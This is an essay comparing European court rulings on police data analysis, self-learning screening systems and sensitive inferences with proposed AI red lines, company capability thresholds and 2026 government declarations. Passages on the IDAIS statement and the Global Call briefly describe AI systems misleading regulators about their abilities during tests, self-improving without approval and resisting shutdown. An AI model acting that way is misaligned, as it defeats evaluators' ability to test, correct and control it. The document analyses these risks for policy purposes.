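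The German ban applies when parliament lets the police analyse data before there is an identifiable danger. Parliament must then explicitly exclude self-learning systems. The Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that such systems can refine the profiles officers use or create new ones, and can move so far from their original programming that the state can no longer supervise them. It also warned that outsiders could manipulate software from private or foreign suppliers unnoticed.

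Even where no explicit ban applies, the police need special procedural safeguards for self-learning systems. The court did not say what these must be, and it did not review the safeguards in Hesse and Hamburg because that part of the complaint was inadmissible.

These bans resemble the red line in the scientists' consensus statement of March 2024 that no AI system should be able to improve itself without human approval and help. But the judges wanted someone to be able to check and explain a result, while the scientists were worried about losing control of AI altogether.

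### Did the EU court ban machine learning?

Lawyers disagree about how much paragraph 194 excludes. On a broad reading, it effectively bans machine learning for passenger screening. Rotenberg (2022), in *The Law of Artificial Intelligence and the Protection of Fundamental Rights*, writes that the court "drew a red line for machine learning techniques", which typically rely on statistical inferences. The wording gives this reading some support, because the judges put "machine learning" in brackets after "self-learning systems", as if the two were the same. The argument about opacity does too, because it also applies to many systems that never change after training.

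On a narrow reading, the court excluded only systems that can change their criteria without human review, because otherwise its words about human intervention would add nothing. Gerards, on Verfassungsblog, calls the passage ambiguous and thinks it allows machine learning under very strict conditions. Another Verfassungsblog post (2023) describes the exact scope as debatable but the requirement of meaningful human intervention as beyond doubt.

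Biltgen, one of the judges who decided the case, repeated the passage in his 2024 speech without settling the question. But the other cases he discussed fit the narrow reading better. In 2006 the court ruled against Spain, which had refused entry or a visa to two Algerians married to Spanish citizens solely because German authorities had put them on a shared alert list without giving a reason. That case involved no machine learning, but the court already objected to officials acting on a result they had not examined.

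In 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted automated analysis of everyone's phone and internet traffic data during a serious threat to national security, if the models were reliable and a person re-examined every hit. In 2023 the court held that a credit score counts as an automated decision when a bank relies heavily on it, though member states could still permit such scoring with suitable safeguards. Neither ruling depended on whether the software had learned its criteria from data.

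### A model trained once and then frozen

The two readings give different results for a model that no longer changes. Suppose a police unit trains a model on ten years of bookings, some made by people later convicted of drug smuggling. The unit tests the model, stops changing it on 1 January and uses it for a year. In March it flags Nora Brandt, who booked a flight to Bogotá two days before departure and is travelling without a suitcase.

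On the broad reading, the unit may not use the model at all, because it came from machine learning. On the narrow reading, paragraph 194 does not exclude the model, since the criteria were fixed before Brandt booked and only the unit can change them. The rest of the judgment still applies, so the criteria must take account of facts in a passenger's favour and must not discriminate, even indirectly. Brandt must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work, so that she can decide whether to go to court. The judges must also be able to examine both.

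The outcome therefore also depends on how readable the model is. In the table, "lawful" assumes that the unit respects the other safeguards.

| Screening software | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criteria that officers wrote themselves | Lawful | Lawful |
| Eight weighted factors that a program learned from old cases and officers then approved | Unlawful | Lawful |
| A large neural network, frozen after training | Unlawful | Lawful only if the unit can explain its matches |
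| A neural network that retrains itself every night without review | Unlawful | Unlawful |

The dispute matters most for the list of eight factors. The broad reading seems hard to defend there, because officers can read every factor and could lawfully have written the same list from experience.

The frozen neural network is a harder case. In February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU court suggested that a company might explain an automated credit assessment by telling the customer how different data would have changed the result. A unit could do that without anyone understanding how the network works. But that case concerned a refused phone contract, and police suspicion is more serious. If Brandt learns that she would have passed if she had brought a suitcase, she still does not know whether the model used something like her choice of airport as a stand-in for her ethnic origin.

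A frozen model also soon loses its relevance. Gerards compares training to taking a snapshot, and the data keep changing afterwards. The unit therefore has a reason to retrain the model, and officials would have to review each new version. If they can't interpret a network, they can only test what it does with sample bookings, and the judgment leaves open whether such testing counts as review.

German law has the same gap. The Constitutional Court contrasted self-learning systems with rigidly programmed ones. A frozen neural network is neither, because it no longer changes but nobody wrote its criteria. The court noted that even fixed programs can be too complex to check and may need protective rules, so the network would not escape regulation. But a statute that excluded only "self-learning systems" might still allow it. Most large language models also run with fixed weights after release,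 so a ban on software that changes itself, read narrowly, would not cover them, however dangerous their abilities were.

### How courts and states have used the ruling

Eight months later, the German judges cited paragraph 195 in the police-software case. They adopted its point about opacity but did not rule out police use of self-learning systems.

France's Constitutional Council also continued to accept machine learning under human control in a May 2023 case whose file listed its 2018 decision. The Council reviewed a law on camera surveillance for the Paris Olympics, which allowed software to scan video for events such as a crowd surge or an abandoned bag. The software could be built with machine learning. The Council upheld this use because people had to remain in control of the software and any changes to it, and because an alert could not by itself justify a measure against anyone.

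In October 2023 the Belgian Constitutional Court, which had referred the passenger case to the EU's Court of Justice, annulled parts of the Belgian law. In December 2022 and again in March 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, urged all member states to adapt their rules.

Much of this follow-up concerned other parts of the judgment, such as how long states may keep the data and when they may process data on flights within the EU. According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), states may process data on such flights only if they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. No later ruling appears to have decided whether a frozen model is lawful for passenger screening.

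### The reach of a power and the ability of a machine

When the German court judged the police laws by their potential, it meant what the laws allowed the police to do. AI researchers use "capability" to mean what a system can technically do. Either can change without the other. If Hesse's parliament forbade the police to score individuals, the legal power would become less intrusive at once, although Palantir's software would have the same capabilities. If Palantir removed the scoring feature but the law still allowed scoring, the court would assess the law as severely as before.

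Judges have assessed what a technology can do in only a few cases. The Strasbourg court considered what a back door would let anyone do, and the US Supreme Court considered how much a location database could reveal. The EU court and the French Council made a system's lawfulness depend on whether it could change its own rules. All of these cases concerned what a state may do with a technology or demand from a company, not whether a company may build the technology.

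Judges can strike down a legal power, and a parliament can narrow it by changing a few words in a statute. Neither can remove an ability from a trained model this way, and the developer may not even know the model has it.

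## Absolute limits and barred subjects

Advocates of AI red lines want rules that hold however good the reason for breaking them, but few of the limits in the case law are absolute. Police may use even the most intrusive of the three levels of analysis if they can show an identifiable danger to somebody's life.

A threshold like this sets out what the state must show before it may act. An absolute limit forbids the act, so a judge who finds that a measure crosses it does not consider what the measure would achieve. A limit is conditional if the act would be lawful given the best possible reason for it, such as stopping a bombing, and every safeguard a parliament could write.

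### Bugging a suspect's home

German constitutional law protects the core area of private life, the innermost private sphere, without weighing it against other interests. The leading case arose after the German parliament amended the Basic Law in 1998 to let police use hidden microphones to listen to conversations in homes where they expected to find a suspect. Several people challenged the amendment and its implementing statute.

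In Germany even a constitutional amendment can be unconstitutional, because Article 79(3) of the Basic Law bars amendments that affect human dignity and a few other principles. The Federal Constitutional Court (2004) upheld an amendment on bugging homes because it read the amendment as permitting only laws that respect the core area of private life. It found parts of the implementing statute incompatible with the Basic Law and gave parliament until 30 June 2005 to fix them. Until then, the police could continue bugging homes if they respected dignity and proportionality.

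The judges conceded that some people will think solving a very serious crime matters more than a suspect's dignity, but they held that the state may not weigh the two at all. Proportionality applies only to surveillance that stays outside the core.

The core covers the expression of feelings, reflections, highly personal experiences and sexuality. People usually express these to somebody, so it also covers conversations with a spouse, close relatives or intimate friends, religious confession, and sometimes consultations with a doctor. Conversations with a defence lawyer also help to protect dignity, because they keep the accused from becoming a mere object of the proceedings. The court did not directly connect the right of journalists and members of parliament to refuse to give evidence with the core, since that right serves the press and parliament.

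A conversation about a specific crime that somebody has committed falls outside the core, even if a husband and wife have it in bed, but feelings that could at most explain a motive remain protected as part of the core.

This definition makes an absolute rule workable for the police, but it still requires some weighing of interests. Whether a matter belongs to the core depends partly on how much it affects other people or the common good, and judges can disagree about that. In 1989 the court split four to four over whether a murder trial could use the defendant's private notes about his inner struggles. A tie means the court finds no violation, so the notes could still be used.

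### Must the police listen to learn that they may not?

The court protects the core twice, when the police collect information and when they evaluate it. Suppose the police suspect Nora Brandt's husband of selling guns with two partners, and a panel of three judges lets them bug his kitchen.

Before they listen, the police must predict what they will hear, based on the place and the people present. On Monday the partners are coming to dinner and will probably talk about guns, so the police may listen. On Tuesday only Brandt is coming, to discuss the separation. The police must presume that a conversation between spouses in a home is private, so they may not listen unless they have specific indications that the couple will talk about the guns.

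If the partners leave early on Monday and Brandt arrives in tears, the officer must stop listening. The court thought that automatic recording alone may be unlawful because somebody has to be able to stop it when this happens. If the recorder kept running, the police must delete the private part and may not use it for anything, including leads in other cases. An independent body has to decide whether doubtful material is usable, because the people concerned usually don't know about the recording and so cannot object.

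Two of the eight judges, Jaeger and Hohmann-Dennhardt, thought the amendment itself was void. Because a home is closed to the outside world, the police can only guess what people are saying in it until they listen, and by then they may already have heard something they were not allowed to hear. The two judges concluded that a home where a suspect is alone or with family or close friends needs complete protection.

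The majority replied that a forecast is feasible, and that the police may never listen just to find out whether a conversation is private. However, it allowed them to listen and sort what they heard if nothing suggested beforehand that they would hear something private. It accepted that mistakes would happen and required that the mistakes have no further consequences. The dissent seems right that this tolerates some intrusions into a sphere the court calls inviolable. In practice, only the bans on knowingly listening to such conversations and on using them are absolute.

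The ban on collection is even weaker for secret searches of computers. Software that copies a hard disk cannot reliably distinguish a diary from an invoice, so the court has since allowed the police to copy first where technical filters fail. An independent body must then remove private material before investigators read the rest. Developers would face a similar difficulty under an AI red line, because they can confirm that a model has a forbidden capability only after training it.

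The 2004 judgment sets another absolute limit, on the amount of surveillance. Long-term surveillance that covers almost every movement and expression of someone's life violates dignity because the state could use it to build a personality profile, even if nobody ever does. The court referred to the census judgment for this limit, and the idea goes back to its 1969 statement on dignity.

### An intimate conclusion from ordinary records

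Plans for police data analysis have made the core area a political issue again. The federal government wants to add two clauses to the Code of Criminal Procedure, one on biometric searches and one on automated analysis. Brüning (2026), in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, objects that the thresholds are too low and that the police would not need a judge's approval. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026), the government answered written questions from the opposition party AfD in October 2026, partly about how the planned analysis powers would protect the core area.

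The 2004 safeguards are hard to transfer to software because they rely on an officer who hears when a conversation changes and can switch off the microphone. A program searches thousands of files before anyone looks at the result. Rohrbach argues more broadly that analysis needs limits based on human rights because human limits are becoming obsolete.

Excluding data by origin keeps out only some intimate material. Parliament must keep recordings from bugged homes out of precautionary analysis, but a seized phone can also contain love letters. In 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court did not examine whether Hesse and Hamburg had sufficiently limited the reuse of data from bugged homes and tapped phones.

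A program could also reach an intimate conclusion from non-intimate records. If Brandt's phone spends every Friday night at a colleague's address, software may suggest that they are lovers, even though no officer has listened to their conversations. No German court appears to have decided whether the core area protects her from that conclusion. The reasons for the rule suggest that it should, since the state would learn what it could not lawfully have overheard. But the 2004 safeguards protect conversations, and the police-software ruling treats new conclusions as a matter of proportionality.

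### The essence of a right

EU law also sets an absolute limit. Article 52(1) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights allows laws to restrict rights but requires them to respect the essence of each right, the part that no law may take away, whatever its aim. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), a measure that affects the essence is unlawful, without any need to assess whether it is necessary or proportionate.

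The best-known example is *Schrems I*. Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data protection regulator that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could access it. The regulator refused to investigate because the European Commission had decided in 2000 that companies following a set of "safe harbour" principles protected data adequately. On 6 October 2015 the EU Court of Justice declared the Commission's decision invalid.

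In *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner*, as summarised by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), the court held that a law giving authorities generalised access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. It added that a law giving people no legal means to see, correct or erase data about themselves fails to respect the essence of the right to an effective remedy.

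These findings may not have decided the case. The court also had a formal reason for invalidity, which was that the Commission had never stated that the United States in fact ensured adequate protection. The court said it therefore did not need to examine the safe harbour principles. A commentary on Verfassungsblog argues instead that the invalidity follows from the finding on private life. The formal reading fits the text better, so the most famous finding, on the essence of privacy, may have been unnecessary to the result.

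The court has applied this limit to the content of messages, but not to what someone could infer from other data. In *Digital Rights Ireland* and *Tele2 Sverige*, it held that storing everyone's traffic data left the essence of private life intact because the laws did not cover content. Yet in *Tele2* it also said that a profile built from such data is no less sensitive than content, which is hard to reconcile with the view that only access to content can touch the essence. The distinction does keep the absolute limit easy to apply, since a judge can tell content from a call record more easily than a revealing profile from a harmless one.

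The court rarely finds that the essence of a right has been violated. It also declined to do so for airline passenger data, which can reveal a good deal, but mostly about a person's travel. For the right to private life, it appears to have found such a violation only in *Schrems I* and in a judgment of 21 April 2026 against Hungary. The Hungarian case concerned a law restricting content that portrays homosexuality or gender transition, not conclusions drawn from stored data. The law's title linked LGBTI people with convicted paedophiles. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Values of the European Union* (2026), the law undermined the essence of the rights to private life, non-discrimination and free expression, so Hungary could not justify it as protecting children.

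The same law had also widened access to criminal records on sexual offences, and the court applied a conditional limit to that part. Such access can be lawful, but Hungary had not defined precisely enough who could ask for the records and when.

In the Hungarian case, the Advocate General's opinion, which preceded the judgment, argued that Article 2 of the EU Treaty, which lists the Union's values, imposes "red lines" that a state crosses by negating those values (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The court did find a separate breach of Article 2, for the first time in an action against a member state. Río Santos (2026), in *Making Article 2 TEU Justiciable*, points out that only manifest and particularly serious violations count. The Hungarian law repeated one discriminatory premise across four sectors, had no scientific basis for it and had an insult in its title. The judgment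 does not settle how many of these features a future law could lack and still breach Article 2. That uncertainty may be acceptable in a rule against extreme laws, but an AI developer would need to know where the line is before training a model.

### Political opinions in Spain

Some limits depend on the subject of a conclusion. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data on subjects that need special protection, including political opinions, religion, health, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. It allows exceptions, including explicit consent.

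In December 2018 Spain added a clause to its electoral law that relied on another exception, for important public interests. The clause let political parties compile people's political opinions as part of their election activities, provided there were "adequate safeguards", which it did not describe. Spain's ombudsman challenged the clause, and the Constitutional Court unanimously struck it down in judgment 76/2019 of 22 May 2019, four days before the European elections.

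The court faulted Parliament for not saying which public interest justified compiling the opinions, not limiting how parties could do it, and not writing the safeguards into the law. The danger was easy to see after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy used Facebook data to target voters.

The judgment removed parties' permission to compile political opinions under that clause, but they could still keep data on their own members under the GDPR or ask voters for explicit consent. A neighbouring paragraph, which let parties use data from websites and other public sources for their campaigns, remained in force because the ombudsman had not challenged it. The court wrote that the clause's faults infringed the duty to preserve the "essential content" of the right, but added that Parliament could remedy them. Similar words in different constitutions therefore do not always mark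 an absolute limit.

Spain's data protection agency had meanwhile tried to save the clause with a circular issued in March 2019. The circular let parties compile only opinions people had freely expressed, and forbade them to use AI or big-data techniques to infer anyone's ideology from other data. This ban on an inference was unusually direct, and more specific than anything in the judgment. But the safeguards had to come from parliament, so the circular could not save the clause.

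### When a spouse's name is sensitive

A rule about sensitive subjects is easy to evade if it covers only data that include the sensitive fact itself. The EU Court of Justice addressed this in case C-184/20, decided on 1 August 2022. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and its ethics commission published much of each declaration online. The director of an environmental organisation refused to file one. The form asked for the name of the director's spouse or partner, from which a reader could infer the director's sexual orientation.

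The court held that data which can reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, through comparison or deduction, count as sensitive data. It also held that EU law barred Lithuania from publishing online the names of spouses, partners, relatives and other contacts, or details of every transaction above 3,000 euros. The judgment did not stop the ethics commission from collecting the declarations and checking them for conflicts of interest, or forbid anyone to guess a person's sexual orientation from other sources.

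Later rulings extended the principle. In 2023, in a case about Meta, the court held that the principle applies whether or not the revealed fact is correct and whether or not the company wanted to know it. In 2024 it held that an online order for non-prescription medicine is health data, even though the customer may be buying the medicine for someone else.

The resulting rule is so wide that a payroll office that records its employees' spouses would be processing data about sexual orientation. The 1983 census judgment was similarly broad, though it let the state justify most uses. The GDPR also has exceptions, but they are narrower than those for ordinary data, so harmless uses may not qualify. The EU's AI Act instead bans a few named practices.

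### Five absolute limits

The table lists the main limits from these cases, five of which are absolute. The bans on cataloguing a personality, watching someone almost completely and recording everything citizens do all rule out a state that knows nearly everything about people. No German government has openly proposed such a state, so a court loses little by ruling it out forever. None of the five limits bans a technology. Only the one protecting the core area of private life is defined by subject, and it was one of the reasons parts of the 1998 statute on bugging homes were held unconstitutional.

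| What the state or a company may not do | Absolute or conditional | What would make it lawful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Register and catalogue a person's whole personality (Germany, 1969) | Absolute | Nothing |
| Knowingly listen to the core area of private life, or use what was overheard (Germany, 2004) | Absolute | Nothing |
| Watch someone so completely that a personality profile could result (Germany, 2004) | Absolute | Nothing |
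| Keep a complete record of how citizens use their freedoms (Germany, 2010) | Absolute | Nothing |
| Give authorities generalised access to the content of communications (EU, 2015) | Absolute | Nothing |
| Pass census answers to offices that decide about individuals (Germany, 1983) | Conditional | A precise statute that does not mix incompatible purposes |
| Search the records of millions for possible terrorists (Germany, 2006) | Conditional | A specific danger |
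| Keep everyone's DNA after an arrest (Strasbourg, 2008) | Conditional | Rules that distinguish by age, offence and outcome |
| Store everyone's traffic and location data (EU, 2014 to 2022) | Conditional | A genuine threat to national security, a time limit and independent review |
| Decide about people solely by an algorithm that revises its own rules (France, 2018) | Conditional | Human control and validation of the changes |
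| Compile voters' political opinions (Spain, 2019) | Conditional | Explicit consent, or a statute with a stated purpose, limits and safeguards |
| Screen passengers with self-learning systems (EU, 2022) | Conditional | Human review of changes to the criteria, on the narrow reading |
| Process data that indirectly reveal a sensitive fact (EU, 2022) | Conditional | An exception in the GDPR, such as explicit consent |
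| Run open-ended analyses of pooled police data (Germany, 2023) | Conditional | An identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest |
| Store everyone's IP addresses to fight minor offences (EU, 2024) | Conditional | Watertight separation from other data |
| Make a messaging service weaken encryption for all its users (Strasbourg, 2024) | Conditional in form, since the court called it disproportionate | Perhaps a method that affects only the suspects |
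| Obtain phone locations around a crime scene (United States, 2026) | Conditional | A valid warrant |

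## What counts as a red line in AI governance

People who work on AI policy use "red line" for quite different rules, such as a statute that bars employers from using software to read their staff's emotions and a proposal that nobody may build a system able to copy itself. An employer breaks the statute by using a product in a certain way, whereas a developer could break the proposed rule before anyone had used the system.

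### Use, behaviour and capability

A use ban prohibits using a system for a stated purpose but leaves the system itself lawful. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, suggested one to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he thought all countries could agree to prohibit the use of AI to develop biological weapons. A terrorist who asked a chatbot for help making such a weapon would break that rule, but the company that built the chatbot would not.

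A ban on behaviour limits what the system itself does, especially what it does unasked. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* gives the example of a rule that an AI system must refuse every request for help with a biological weapon, even if a user tries to trick it. Under this rule, the developer is at fault if the system complies, but the model may contain the knowledge as long as nobody can extract it. If a developer could guarantee that, the rule would achieve the same as a capability red line, but users keep finding ways around refusals.

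An AI system crosses a capability red line if it has the prohibited ability. Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) proposed in 2024 that no AI system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". A developer could cross this line by releasing such a system, even if nobody had misused it yet.

Campaigners do not use these labels consistently. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society manage, divides its examples into uses and "behaviors", and describes behaviours as what AI systems can do. The post on the OECD site describes them as actions that a system must never take. A legislator who asked for a "behavioural red line" could therefore get a rule about what a system can do or a rule about what it does. The table sorts some proposals by their wording rather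 than by these labels.

| Wording of the prohibition | Source | Kind of rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "delegation of nuclear launch authority" to AI systems | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Use ban |
| Use of AI "for social scoring and mass surveillance" | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Use ban |
| Taking actions to "unduly increase its power and influence" | IDAIS | Ban on behaviour |
| Being able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses" | IDAIS | Capability red line |
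| Developing systems "that cannot be immediately terminated" if people lose control of them | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Capability red line |

### The EU's bans on inferences

The best-known current bans on uses of AI are in Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act and have applied since 2 February 2025. Some concern manipulation or the mass collection of faces from the internet. Four concern drawing conclusions about people and resemble some of the court rulings on sensitive subjects and police analysis.

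| What nobody may use AI to do | What remains allowed |
| --- | --- |
| Predict that a person will commit a crime, based solely on profiling or on personality traits | Supporting a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime |
| Infer the emotions of people at work or in education from biometric data, such as a face or a voice | Systems for medical or safety reasons |
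| Sort individuals by biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and categorising biometric data in law enforcement |
| Score people over time by their behaviour or character, if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or out of proportion to what they did | Lawful assessments for a specific purpose, such as a credit check based on relevant financial data |

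The word "solely" makes the ban on crime prediction narrow. Police may not label a man a future burglar just because software finds that he resembles past burglars. If a witness saw him trying door handles, software may help officers assess his involvement. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind the courts, also leave most place-based forecasts outside the ban. Police may therefore use software to predict which streets will have burglaries next week, even though residents there will see more police.

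The ban on reading emotions depends on the kind of data as well as the conclusion. If Nora Brandt from the earlier examples works in a call centre, her employer may not use software to infer from her voice that she is angry. Under the guidelines, the employer may run similar software on her emails without breaking Article 5, because written text is not biometric data, though data protection and employment law still apply. The call centre may also analyse its customers' voices, because they are not its staff. An employer may use a camera to detect that a lorry driver is tired, since the Act does not treat tiredness as an emotion.

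An employer can still lawfully reach the forbidden conclusion by analyzing emails instead of biometric data. Legislators had a reason to limit the rule to biometric data, since people can control their words more easily than their faces. But a rule meant to stop employers from reaching the conclusion at all would have to cover emails too.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI, but not the abilities those uses rely on. Many general-purpose models can guess from a recording whether a speaker is upset, and companies may sell such models in the EU. The Commission expects these companies to build in reasonable safeguards against foreseeable prohibited uses and to exclude those uses in their terms. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and most research and testing before a product reaches the market.

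In March 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments each backed a further ban, on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. This ban does not concern inference, but it comes closer to a capability rule, because the Parliament's version covered systems that can make such images and exempted those with effective safeguards against this use. Forbidding customers to make the images would not be enough, and a developer would have to control what the system can be made to do.

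National authorities enforce Article 5 and, since August 2025, have been able to fine a company up to 35 million euros or seven per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Several member states were late to name the responsible authority, and no fine under Article 5 had become public by early 2026. The threat of a fine may have kept some products off the market, but nobody can tell how many from the absence of cases.

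### What scientists and campaigners want

The IDAIS statement covers five subjects: self-copying and self-improvement, seeking power, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and deception. The red line on deception rules out any system that can regularly mislead its designers or regulators about its ability to cross the other four lines or its likelihood of doing so. This protects the other four, because an inspector could not tell whether a system complied with them if it could hide its abilities during a test.

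The IDAIS scientists wanted to put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show with tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that a system will not cross a red line. Governments would register models and training runs above certain computing-power or capability thresholds. Countries that did not adopt the common standards would lose access to global markets.

Some of the five lines are not absolute in the sense used for the court rulings. A system may copy or improve itself if people explicitly approve and assist, so a laboratory that approves each step complies. The statement does not specify who must approve, and a company's own engineers might be enough. The line on weapons of mass destruction has no such exception, although the word "substantially" makes it debatable whether the line covers a system that helps only a little.

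The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has wider support but does not specify what the red lines should be. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. They want an agreement by the end of 2026 that includes "robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers list examples of red lines but endorse none of them, and expect scientists and diplomats to work out the definitions.

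This makes the appeal easy to sign, but it leaves the hardest part for later. Several of the examples combine limits on what a system can do with limits on how people use or release it. One would prohibit deploying systems that can persuade people better than human experts, but only if somebody uses them to manipulate large populations, so a company could still build and sell such a system for teaching or therapy. Another would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure, which seems to allow a controlled release.

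The organisers report that six workshops in five countries all identified the same six areas of concern: loss of control, offensive hacking, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation, children's safety, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This is some evidence that experts from different countries worry about similar things, although the participants are likely to have read the same proposals beforehand. Agreeing on a list of subjects is also much less than agreeing on a rule.

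In September 2026 the two organisations behind the Global Call issued a narrower appeal with AI Safety Connect. Their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urges countries to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds better versions of itself without human guidance.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on an international red line for AI capabilities, but they had agreed to ban a few uses of AI, mostly in non-binding documents. All 193 UNESCO member states adopted a recommendation in 2021 that rejects AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. In 2024, the leaders of the United States and China agreed that people, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. That is the closest the two main AI powers have come to a shared red line, and it prohibits a use that neither had publicly planned.

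The subject came up repeatedly at the United Nations in the autumn of 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, reports that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, asked for agreed international limits. On 21 September the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which asks companies for safety protocols with mandatory testing before release. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", but leaves the states to decide what to do when they meet.

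President Trump opposed international control of AI the next day, telling the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for it (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). A week later, he and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

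The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by President Macron of France. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as six states and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom were on the list a day later. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

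Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits governments, researchers and developers to setting up a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publishing findings that are not sensitive, and sharing warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promise to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to provide mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.

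The promise about shutdown is the part most like a red line because it resembles one of the Global Call's examples, a ban on systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of them. But the declaration prohibits no capability and sets no level of risk at which a company must stop. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth. The commitments could still help with a later prohibition, because governments cannot enforce a limit on capabilities until they have comparable ways of testing for them.

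At the end of a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Even if member states meet his deadline, the framework could arrive almost a year after the date in the Global Call.

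### How companies set capability thresholds

Companies went further than governments in naming dangerous capabilities, though mostly without prohibiting them. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". These are capability thresholds, not red lines, because a developer with adequate safeguards may proceed.

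The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, defines two levels, "High" and "Critical", in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model is High in biology if it could give someone with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A model is Critical if it could open up entirely new ways of causing severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

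To find out whether a model has reached a given capability level, OpenAI first runs automated tests that are easy to repeat. If the results are worrying, specialists examine the model more closely, for instance by trying to use it for a realistic task. They are supposed to look for the full ability an attacker could draw out. An internal safety group reviews the results and planned safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides.

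OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches the High level, and also during development if the model reaches the Critical level. For hacking abilities at the Critical level, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* quotes OpenAI's rule to "halt further development" until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. This is about as close as a company's own policy comes to a red line, since the work must stop before anyone has used the model. However, OpenAI itself decides which safeguards would be adequate, and can continue once it has specified them.

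In July 2025 OpenAI decided to treat its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, a level below Critical, although it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached the High threshold. It added safeguards and released the product.

### One model under two names

Anthropic separated capability from access even more visibly on 9 November 2026, the day it signed the Paris Call. The company explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable is available to the public and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

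A hospital's security team might want to know whether an intruder could take over its network. Mythos may give the team a working attack that shows which flaw to repair first. Fable should refuse a member of the public who asks for the same thing. The model could in principle help both, and Anthropic decides which one it will help.

A capability red line on this kind of hacking would apply to the model, and so would affect both products. The hospital and the criminal would both lose the tool. The hospital's loss may be justified if criminals can defeat Fable's safeguards or steal the model, but Anthropic's arrangement avoids it as long as the safeguards hold. The arrangement resembles the watertight separation in the French copyright case, except that the EU court there required an outside authority to check the barrier regularly.

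### A power to block training

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed that governments should be able to do more than check, and set out principles for a US law on frontier AI. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security.

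Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes the strongest part of the proposal, that the government should be able to block "both commercial model releases and internal frontier training/deployments" that present an unacceptable risk to the public. The government would have to follow a defined administrative procedure, so that officials could not decide arbitrarily or in secret.

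Amodei's proposal would give officials a new kind of power over developers, because they could stop a model before it was finished. But it would not set a red line, which names a capability in advance and prohibits it for everyone. Amodei's agency would judge one model at a time. It might block a model in March and allow a similar one in June because its developer had improved the security. This makes the proposal more flexible, but also makes it depend heavily on how "unacceptable" is interpreted.

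Amodei also wants a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. After a company has trained a much more capable model, it would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. During this temporary use ban, the model could write software or search for new drugs, but not do research on improving AI.

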